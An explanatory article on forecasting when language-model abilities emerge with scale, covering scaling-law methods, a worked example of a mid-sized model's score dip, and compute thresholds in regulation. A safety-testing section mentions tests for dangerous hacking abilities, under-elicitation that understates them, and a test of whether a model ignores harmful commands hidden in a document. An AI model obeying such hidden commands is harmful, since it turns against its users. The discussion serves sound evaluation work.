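If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be correct, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 removes one wrong token on average but adds only half a percentage point to the score, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 removes half a token and adds 25 percentage points. On a test of 100 such questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.6 would have a more than even chance of getting every question wrong, and the ability would seem to be absent.

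Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped with size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that more than 92 percent of its reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. That share is weak evidence on its own, because many BIG-Bench tasks may use those two metrics. As stronger evidence, the jumps disappeared when they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

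Other jumps still appear when the metric changes. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one mixture of English and Chinese text. Scores on 8 of 12 tasks improved from the start. Scores on MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of school mathematics problems stayed near chance until a model's loss fell to about 2.2. The jump on the two exams remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to the correct option.

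The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a 25 percent probability. A smooth Brier curve can therefore mean that a model has become less overconfident in its guesses, not that it knows more answers. This could also explain part of the LaMDA result. The successful and failed training runs that Zhao and colleagues found on the addition task also stayed in separate groups under a continuous score.

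A smoother metric helps a forecaster only if it can predict the score that matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may find the smooth alternative only after seeing the jump. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved while accuracy stayed flat, but the loss didn't show at what scale accuracy would start to rise.

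### From compute to loss to score

The best-known forecast of a downstream score is OpenAI's for GPT-4 on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems. OpenAI measured each smaller model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that solved a problem, and fitted

−average log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where C is training compute and α and k are fitted constants. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the fit could include only problems that every model solved at least once. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, credit OpenAI with predicting across a 1,000-fold range of compute, but only for abilities that had already appeared. More attempts per problem can reveal very low pass rates, at a price. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts needs about 100,000 attempts, on average, for its first success.

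Bhagia and colleagues' 2025 model ladders predict accuracy on a task in two steps. The first step is to train a series of small models and fit a formula that predicts the loss on the task's correct answers from N and D. The second is to fit a curve that predicts accuracy from that loss. If all the small models score at chance, their results don't show how accuracy rises as loss falls, so they can't be used to fit the second curve. Delphi, a 2026 ladder of open models, had this problem, so its developer fitted the second curve to other developers' models. This assumes that models with equal loss have equal accuracy even when their training data differ, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments contradict.

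Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the error of the second step alone by using a standard S-shaped curve to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from the true future loss. The average error was still 3.56 percentage points, and it was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar models.

Their alternative, NeuNeu, is a small neural network trained on 9,504 accuracy curves from other researchers' training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Its inputs are the accuracies measured so far and the probabilities that the model being forecast assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. From the first 20 percent of a training run, it predicts accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 points. About 90 percent of the improvement over the fixed curve came from using a network that takes the earlier accuracies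 as input, and the rest came from adding the token probabilities. NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates are also fairly accurate, since its 80 percent intervals contained 77.6 percent of the results.

That is useful for deciding whether to finish a run, but the forecast extends only five times ahead in training tokens, at a fixed model size, and doesn't predict a large model's scores from small models. The low error is also weak evidence that NeuNeu can predict sudden jumps, because many of these scores barely moved. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training set gave an error of only 3.9 points. NeuNeu's largest error was 5.3 points, on BoolQ.

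Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws (2024) don't require training new models. The method compresses the benchmark scores of public models from many families into a few general measures of ability. Within each family, these measures rise with the logarithm of training compute, at a rate specific to that family. An S-shaped curve then links the measures to performance on the target task. Combining families provides many more data points than a single family can. However, Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, object that such methods usually fit their curves to data that include models already past the threshold at which the ability appears. The methods can then estimate how an ability will grow, but they don't predict when it will first appear.

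### What a loss threshold can predict

In Du and colleagues' experiments, models of different sizes followed the same curve of score against loss. If an ability appears at loss η, the law for a fixed amount of data gives the model size required:

N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

L∞ is the loss an infinitely large model would reach on that data, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Once one model has crossed the threshold, a developer can therefore estimate which other combinations of model size and token count will produce a model that crosses it.

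Forecasters still have to get the threshold from a model that has the ability. The losses of weaker models didn't indicate that it would be 2.2. The value also depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so a forecaster can't apply it directly to another model family. Du and colleagues tested only standard transformers, and they caution that larger models won't necessarily reveal further thresholds.

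### Making the threshold arrive earlier

Snell and colleagues found a way to estimate a threshold that no model has reached. Finetuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples move the threshold further. They finetuned saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the guessing level, A is the slope after the ability appears, and E is the loss at which it appears. E changes with the number of finetuning examples, n, according to

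E = k × (log n)^α + c

Snell and colleagues extrapolated this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the threshold for a model without finetuning. They then tested the prediction on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same family, OpenLLaMA.

| Task | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
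| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A prediction counted as successful if the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. This margin is generous because, under the corrected 2022 law, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters differ in loss by only about 0.06 after a trillion tokens each. A "successful" prediction could therefore still imply the wrong model size. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, but on GSM8K one prediction failed even though an earlier one, from weaker models, had succeeded.

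Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower, and converted this to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The conversion adds further uncertainty. By the corrected 2022 law, limited size adds only 0.08 to the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, so extra parameters alone could never lower the loss by 0.15.

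van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the questions easier instead of training the models on them. One kind of hint puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and another puts in the whole solution with some words hidden. A third adds the next-token scores of a stronger "teacher" model that has read the solution. They fitted accuracy to training compute C and hint level H together:

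accuracy = max(F, G + (A − G) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, F is a floor, and G and A are the curve's lower and upper limits. In this formula, a given increase in H always has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Small models given strong hints can therefore show how the curve rises, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without hints.

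The main test used the Delphi models, whose training budgets run from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Without hints, every model below 10^22 scored between 0.5 and 2 percent on GSM8K, and the largest scored 25.9 percent. The method with a teacher used only models up to 10^20 operations and predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. A curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models up to 10^22 reduced that error by only a point. Across Delphi and four families of released models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

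This is the longest successful forecast of an ability's first appearance among these methods, but the test favoured the method in two ways. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose their formula after seeing how accuracy varied across all the models, including the largest. They also left out of the main results any family in which every model scored zero, on the grounds that predicting zero would be trivial. But a forecaster wouldn't know in advance that the ability would fail to appear, and including these families would show how often the method wrongly predicts that it will.

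The method's average error on Delphi also rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points with one training run per budget instead of up to three. On their own, the simpler hints gave less reliable forecasts, because Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored at most 12 percent even with a full solution in the prompt. For the released model families, forecasts were poor when the teachers came from the same family.

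### Why scores may fall before they rise

All these formulas assume that performance stays flat or improves as models approach the threshold. Wu and Lo found that a flat average can hide opposite trends. They tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct option, and sorted the questions by how well models below the threshold did on them.

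Performance on the hardest questions fell with scale and then rose. Performance on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again, with the second rise starting near the scale where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. Below that scale, the changes in the two groups roughly cancelled out. A dip on the easy questions could therefore come just before overall accuracy improves.

One hard MMLU question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Smaller models gave this answer an average probability of 18 percent, less than any other option, and gave 29 percent to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". The NeQA task contains the same kind of distraction.

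Wu and Lo attribute the dip on easy questions to double descent, but pretraining rarely meets the conditions for that. Some of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted by difficulty. If small models spread their guesses evenly, and medium ones guess more confidently but know no more, the medium models' lucky guesses will make some questions look easy and their unlucky ones will make others look hard. As confidence grows, scores will rise on the first group and fall on the second, and the two changes will cancel out. Wu and Lo's example of a very easy question fits this explanation because it asks for an obscure fact, the share of Americans who supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the curves for another would test the explanation.

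Wu and Lo also used the pattern to make forecasts. They fitted one polynomial to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the threshold. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. On three tasks, this predicted the jump better than an ordinary S-shaped curve did. But they located the threshold by eye on a chart that already included the jump, and chose the polynomials to suit shapes they had seen. A forecaster wouldn't know where the threshold was or which shape to expect.

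### Breaks beyond the largest model

Caballero and colleagues' broken neural scaling laws, published in 2023, can describe curves that change direction. With one break, the formula for an error y at scale x is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The break occurs near x = d. On a logarithmic chart, ignoring the constant a, the slope is −c₀ well before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it, and f sets how gradual the change is. If c₀ is negative and c₁ is positive and larger in magnitude, the error first rises and then falls. Each additional break adds another factor of the same kind.

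When the break lies far beyond the data, x/d is small and the last factor is almost exactly 1. If c₁ = 1, f = 0.25 and the largest model so far has a tenth of the compute at which the break occurs, the break changes that model's reducible error by less than 0.003 percent. At ten times the break's compute, the reducible error is about a tenth of what it would be without the break. Random variation between training runs is far larger than 0.003 percent, so curves with very different values of d, or with no break at all, fit the existing models equally well. A more gradual break, with f = 1, would already have lowered the largest model's error by 9 percent, but a slightly steeper curve without a break could look much the same.

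The extra flexibility therefore helps describe a break already in the data, but it can't reveal a later one. It may not improve predictions even within a known range. Hu and colleagues gave a broken law and the ordinary S-shaped curve the true future loss, and the broken law had a lower average error on 4 of 10 standard benchmarks and a higher one on the other 6. Hints and finetuning have an advantage here because they supply new measurements from beyond the jump.

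### How far ahead each target can be forecast

| Target | Longest range shown | Accuracy of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, similar models and data | 10,000 times the compute | Very close for GPT-4 |
| Average over problems that small models sometimes solve | 1,000 times | Close for most groups of programming problems |
| One task, later in the same training run | 5 times | About 2 points, on 66 tasks |
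| First appearance, using finetuning | 2 to 4 times | Within 0.1 in loss |
| First appearance, using hints | 1,000 times | Within 3 points, in one model ladder |

The first two ranges come largely from GPT-4, and OpenAI controlled the data and methods for both the small models and the large one. An outsider who has to guess the next model's data and methods should expect larger errors. Forecasts for single tasks are much less dependable than forecasts for averages, since Lourie and colleagues could fit a simple curve to only 39 percent of tasks.

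If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, finetuning would give about six to twelve months' warning of a new ability. Hints could in principle give five years' warning, but nobody has yet published such a forecast before the larger model existed. Until someone does, it is safer to forecast an ability that no model has shown only as far as models trained with two to four times as much compute, depending on the task. The evidence for even that range comes from only four tasks in one model family.

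Both methods also need a test with known answers, and hints need worked solutions as well. If nobody has written questions for an ability, there are no small-model scores to extrapolate. Wei and colleagues point out that developers probably don't know everything their existing models can do when prompted.

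## How should a dip across a few model sizes change a forecast?

How much a dip should change a forecast depends on the evidence the forecast uses. Some forecasts that give a date don't use the scores of mid-sized models, so a dip in those scores doesn't affect the date. Others use so few scores that a single model can move the date by months. Bengio (2024), writing on behalf of a group of 75 experts in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, reported no consensus on how to predict progress. Forecasters still have no standard method and use quite different kinds of evidence.

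### What dated forecasts rest on

Parameter count was central to the best-known forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She gave most weight to estimates that start from the human brain. She assumed that such a model would perform about 10^16 operations per second when running at human speed, ten times her central estimate for the brain. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she then inferred a size of about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. That is almost 200 times the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Her formula for training compute was

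training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per second and P is the number of parameters. H is the horizon, roughly how many seconds the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. K × P^α is the number of such horizons the model needs as training data, which grows with the model's size. The median result ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending mostly on H. Cotra noted that mixture-of-experts models don't fit the assumed ratio of computation to parameters.

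To turn this requirement into a date, she estimated how fast effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) would grow. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to this one estimate. Cotra assumed 3.6-fold growth a year, while later figures from Epoch AI put it at 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which she had put at about 30 percent a year and Epoch at about 200 percent. Effective compute would take 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. Published estimates of algorithmic progress still differ widely, so the faster rate isn't settled either.

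Other forecasters extrapolate from release dates and leave out size and compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI reports that growth in time horizons became 40 percent faster in October 2024.

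Release dates are always public, but leading developers rarely disclose their models' size or training compute. More compute also doesn't always produce a better model. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, though it has published neither figure, and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the index, more than 12 points below GPT-5.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well release dates and compute predict benchmark scores. Using 38 models, they fitted each of six methods to the earlier releases and predicted the scores of later ones on six benchmarks. Two methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or PC-1, a weighted combination of scores on other benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the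 best models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute whenever the forecast used an intermediate measure, probably because it also reflects improvements in AI methods. Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo to forecast the performance of AI agents. They expected the best agents to solve 90 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they expected agents to match experts around December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Some periods in their backtest covered only two months, so it provides little evidence about how such methods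 perform over several years.

### Which forecasts a dip can reach

A trend fitted to the best model at each date leaves out every model that doesn't set a record. Epoch's index contains an example from Meta's Llama 2 family.

| Llama 2 model | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 98.4 | 89.3 to 105.2 |
| 13B | 105.6 | 97.5 to 110.8 |
| 34B | 104.6 | 96.0 to 110.3 |
| 70B | 113.6 | 106.0 to 117.5 |

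Meta's 34B model scores a point below its 13B model, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Even a real dip would not have affected the trend in record scores, because GPT-4 had scored 126.2 four months before Meta released any of these models. Similarly, when Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026, the smaller model scored higher (150.2 against 148.7), but the record was already 162.5.

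In the regret experiment, the probe was less accurate for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B. On this broad index, the 13B model scores 7 points higher than the 7B model. The intervals overlap, but there is no sign that the 13B model is generally weaker.

Pimpale and colleagues' method is nearly as insensitive to a dip. They used only record-setting models to predict Elo from release date, but all models to predict benchmark scores from Elo. A mid-sized model would therefore enter only the second step, and would change the result only if its benchmark score were unusually low for its Elo. Cotra's forecast used no such scores.

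A dip in a developer's new flagship model can flatten the frontier trend until another model beats the old record. Otherwise, a dip within a model family mainly matters to someone using that family to predict a larger model's score on a particular task.

### A forecast from three sizes

Suppose that a family's models score 52 percent at 7 billion parameters, 49 at 13 billion and 63 at 70 billion, and that a forecaster wants to know when a larger model will score 80. The simplest method is to fit a straight line to score against log₁₀ N. With N in billions, the least-squares line is

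score = 38.5 + 12.7 × log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in size adds 12.7 points, and the line reaches 80 near 1.8 trillion parameters. If the forecaster leaves out the 13B model, the slope falls to 11 points per tenfold increase, because the other two models differ by exactly a factor of ten in size and by 11 points in score. The line then reaches 80 near 2.5 trillion parameters.

Including the low-scoring 13B model thus makes the forecast more optimistic. The average of the three sizes on a logarithmic scale is about 18.5 billion parameters, so the 13B model is left of the centre. Its low score pulls down the left side of the line and makes it steeper. It also lowers the line as a whole, but the steeper slope outweighs this beyond a score of about 69.

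The direction of the change comes from the spacing of the sizes, so it is not evidence about the ability itself. Suppose the middle model had 34 billion parameters and scored 53.6, which is equally far below the line between the other two. It would then lie to the right of the centre and flatten the fitted line, which would not reach 80 until 7.8 trillion parameters.

We can get a date by assuming that the 70B model is the largest so far, that training compute grows fivefold a year, and that N grows with the square root of compute, in line with the 2022 law. N therefore grows about 2.24-fold a year. The forecast date is 4.1 years away with the 13B model included and 4.4 years away without it, a difference of about four and a half months.

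This difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the line. Fitting a slope and an intercept to three scores leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the error. The 95 percent interval for the slope therefore extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 in a large sample, and runs from −69 to 94 points per tenfold increase in size. Since that range includes zero, the three scores alone can't establish that larger models do better on this task.

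Outside evidence about the noise narrows the interval. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points from the choice of questions, and variation between training runs adds a standard deviation of 1 point, the total standard error is about 1.8 points. The slope then has a 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 18, which puts the date about two and a half to seven and a half years away. This assumes that the trend is a straight line and that nothing unusual happened to any of the models.

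A straight line is doubtful because it would predict scores above 100 percent for models with more than 68 trillion parameters. An S-shaped curve levels off at 100 percent, but its forecast depends on where the curve starts.

| Curve | N for a score of 80, all three models | N without the 13B model | Years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.8 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 4.1 or 4.4 |
| S-curve from 25 to 100 | 2.2 trillion | 3.0 trillion | 4.3 or 4.7 |
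| S-curve from 0 to 100 | 3.6 trillion | 5.4 trillion | 4.9 or 5.4 |

The middle row would suit a test with four answer options, where guessing scores 25. Switching from the straight line to the lowest curve delays the forecast by 10 to 12 months, more than twice the dip's effect on the straight-line forecast.

The growth rate matters even more. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 4.1-year forecast becomes 7.1 years. If compute does grow fivefold a year and better methods also triple its effectiveness each year, the forecast falls to 2.4 years. Every version of the forecast extrapolates to a model with at least several hundred times the effective compute of the 70B model, much further than most published forecasts of single tasks.

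### How each explanation changes the forecast

The forecaster still has to decide what the 13B score means. The table shows how four explanations would change the straight-line forecast.

| Explanation | Central date | Spread | Chance of a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.1 years | About 2.5 to 7.5 years | Unchanged |
| Flawed 13B model | 4.4 years | Slightly wider, with one model fewer | Unchanged |
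| The task truly reverses | 2.5 years if the rise continues | Much wider, with a chance of no date | Higher |
| Missing factor | 4.4 years until someone identifies it | Wider by about 1.5 years each way | Higher if developers can change the factor quickly |

If the dip is noise, all three scores are equally valid and the forecaster should keep them all. The dip then needs no special treatment, because the usual interval already allows for noise.

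A flaw in a model is a reason to exclude its score, but only if separate evidence shows the flaw, such as an unexpectedly high loss or recorded problems during training. A forecaster who excludes models just because their scores look wrong will make the trend look more certain than it is. The next sound model may also seem to jump suddenly from 49, even though the underlying ability has improved at its usual rate.

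If the reversal is real, no single line fits the task's scores. From 13 to 70 billion parameters, the score rises by 19 points per tenfold increase in size. If that continued, a model with about 540 billion parameters would reach 80 in two and a half years. But the same three scores also fit another fall after 70 billion, in which case increasing size alone might never bring the score to 80. The forecaster should therefore assign probability to both outcomes instead of averaging them into one date.

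The missing factor could be anything that differs between the sizes and affects the score, such as the training data, the fine-tuning or the internal organisation that training produced. The 13B model is about 6 points below the line through the other two, a gap that corresponds on that line to a 3.5-fold change in size, or a year and a half of growth. The forecast shortens to 2.9 years if future models gain 6 points from this factor and lengthens to 6.0 years if they lose 6. If developers can change the factor between releases, as they can with fine-tuning, scores could also rise suddenly with no increase in size.

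### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule combines how common each explanation was beforehand with how often it would produce such a dip. The calculation below uses 1,000 imagined model families like the one in the example. Its numbers are illustrative, though a few have some support. The 5 percent rate for flawed models is close to the 2 bad runs in 50 that van der Wal and colleagues found, and the 3 percent rate for true reversals reflects how rarely larger models do clearly worse than smaller ones on ordinary tests.

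| Explanation | Families out of 1,000 | Chance that 13B scores at least 3 points below 7B | Families with such a dip | Probability after the dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 800 | 1% | 8 | 16% |
| Flawed 13B model | 50 | 40% | 20 | 40% |
| The task truly reverses | 30 | 33% | 10 | 20% |
| Missing factor | 120 | 10% | 12 | 24% |

The 1 percent for noise follows from the earlier assumptions. The line through the other two models predicts a gain of 3 points from 7B to 13B, so a drop of 3 points is 6 points below the prediction. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so noise would rarely produce a gap that large.

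The probability that the dip is noise falls from 80 percent to 16 percent because the assumed test is fairly long, at about 1,100 questions. On a test of 250 questions, noise would produce such a dip about 10 percent of the time. Even with the other rates unchanged, the probability that the dip is noise would then be about two thirds. A dip found by searching through many benchmarks is also more likely to be noise than the table suggests. The checks on data, prompts and training would shift the probabilities further.

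Suppose that a true reversal is equally likely to continue upwards or never reach 80, and that the missing factor is equally likely to help or hurt. The median date is then 4.4 years away, the same as in a forecast based only on the 7B and 70B models. But there is now a 22 percent chance of a date within three years, and a 10 percent chance that size alone never produces a score of 80. Ordinary uncertainty about the slope would widen this range further. In this example, the dip should therefore widen the forecast but leave its centre almost unchanged.

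### What a weak mid-sized model means for safety testing

Suppose the test measures a dangerous ability, such as finding ways to break into computer systems. The 13B model's score of 49 shows what that model can do with the prompts and tools the testers gave it. The score is not an upper limit for the 70B model, which scores 14 points higher in the example.

The weak result may understate what the 13B model can do. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple agent set-up with a few basic tools, and it solved about 33 percent of the problems. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2 percent. The 29-point gap came from the surrounding software, the prompts and extra computation during problem solving, not from further training. Testers can therefore create a dip themselves if they put less effort into getting good results from one model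 size than from the others. This mistake is especially serious when a low score allows a developer to release a model.

A developer should test the large model directly, using the best available tools, rather than infer its safety from a smaller one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recommends avoiding large jumps in capability between generations and repeating risk assessments when new ways of using a model appear. Smaller increases in training compute would help avoid such jumps. Training a 70B model takes 5.4 times as much compute as training a 13B model on the same number of tokens. That exceeds the two- to fourfold range over which finetuning has predicted when an ability will appear.

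When a test measures protection, such as whether a model ignores harmful commands hidden in a document, a dip is a warning about the mid-sized model. A better score at 70 billion parameters is only weak evidence that the problem has gone, because scores on the prize tasks sometimes changed direction again beyond the sizes that entrants had tested.

Safety planning should also give more weight to early dates than to the median. In the example, the median is 4.4 years away, but there is a 10 percent chance of a date near two and a half years. If the necessary safeguards take two years to build, a developer who wanted to be ready for the early date would have to start within about six months.

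### What compute thresholds can miss

Regulators can't wait for test results to decide which models developers have to test. Training compute is a convenient first criterion, because developers can estimate it before training begins. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that 10^26 operations could identify models more advanced than any that existed then. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

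As methods improve, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the scope of regulation should eventually depend on more than compute, since better data and algorithms can also produce leading models.

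A July 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash scores 154.4 on Epoch's index, above GPT-5's 150, but its training compute probably falls below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. If it has the same 13 billion active parameters as the original V4-Flash, pretraining would have to use more than 128 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used for the later V4.1-Flash. The total could still exceed the threshold if the later stages of training used a great deal of compute.

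The method of counting parameters can also put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Training V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, but an estimate based on its total backbone parameters would be 1.5 × 10^26, above both thresholds. A rule based on compute should count the operations actually performed, including those in later training stages.

Even an accurate count of training compute doesn't reflect improvements users make later by fine-tuning a model, connecting it to tools or letting it work longer on each problem. A compute threshold will also catch some models that were trained with a lot of compute but turn out to be weak. That is a smaller problem if crossing the threshold only requires a developer to run tests, and the results then determine which safeguards apply. If a mid-sized model performs worse than a smaller one, that is no reason to exempt a larger model from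 those tests.

### When to keep the simple trend

With three scores, a formula that reproduces the dip can be worse than one that ignores it. A quadratic curve in log₁₀ N passes exactly through 52, 49 and 63, but it reaches 80 at 150 billion parameters, a size less than a year away, and passes 100 percent at about 290 billion. The exact fit is no evidence for the curve, because a quadratic can fit any three scores at different sizes.

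Simple trends have also done well in tests on unseen data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier results and measured its error over the following six months. On three of four measures, including Epoch's index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks with no outside tools, a single straight line did best. Several accelerating curves also did well on the first three measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

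The same results show how a simple trend can fail. Epoch AI estimates that the best index score was rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024. A forecaster who extended that line from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 in April 2024 would have predicted about 145 for June 2026. The actual record was 162.5, and the difference is more than a year's progress even at the new, faster rate. No dip in an earlier model family would have helped forecasters predict this change, which came when developers began to train models to reason at length.

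Frontier trends are also weak evidence about individual abilities. Epoch's three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and developers can easily train for better results. Progress on other tasks may be slower.

A forecaster predicting broad progress should therefore keep the simple trend after a dip in one mid-sized model. For a single task, the simple line can still give the central estimate, but with a wider interval around it. A more complex formula should replace the line only after it has predicted the scores of new models more accurately. In the example, training a 34B model with the same recipe would test the two, since the line through the 7B and 70B scores predicts a score of about 59.5 and the quadratic predicts about 53.
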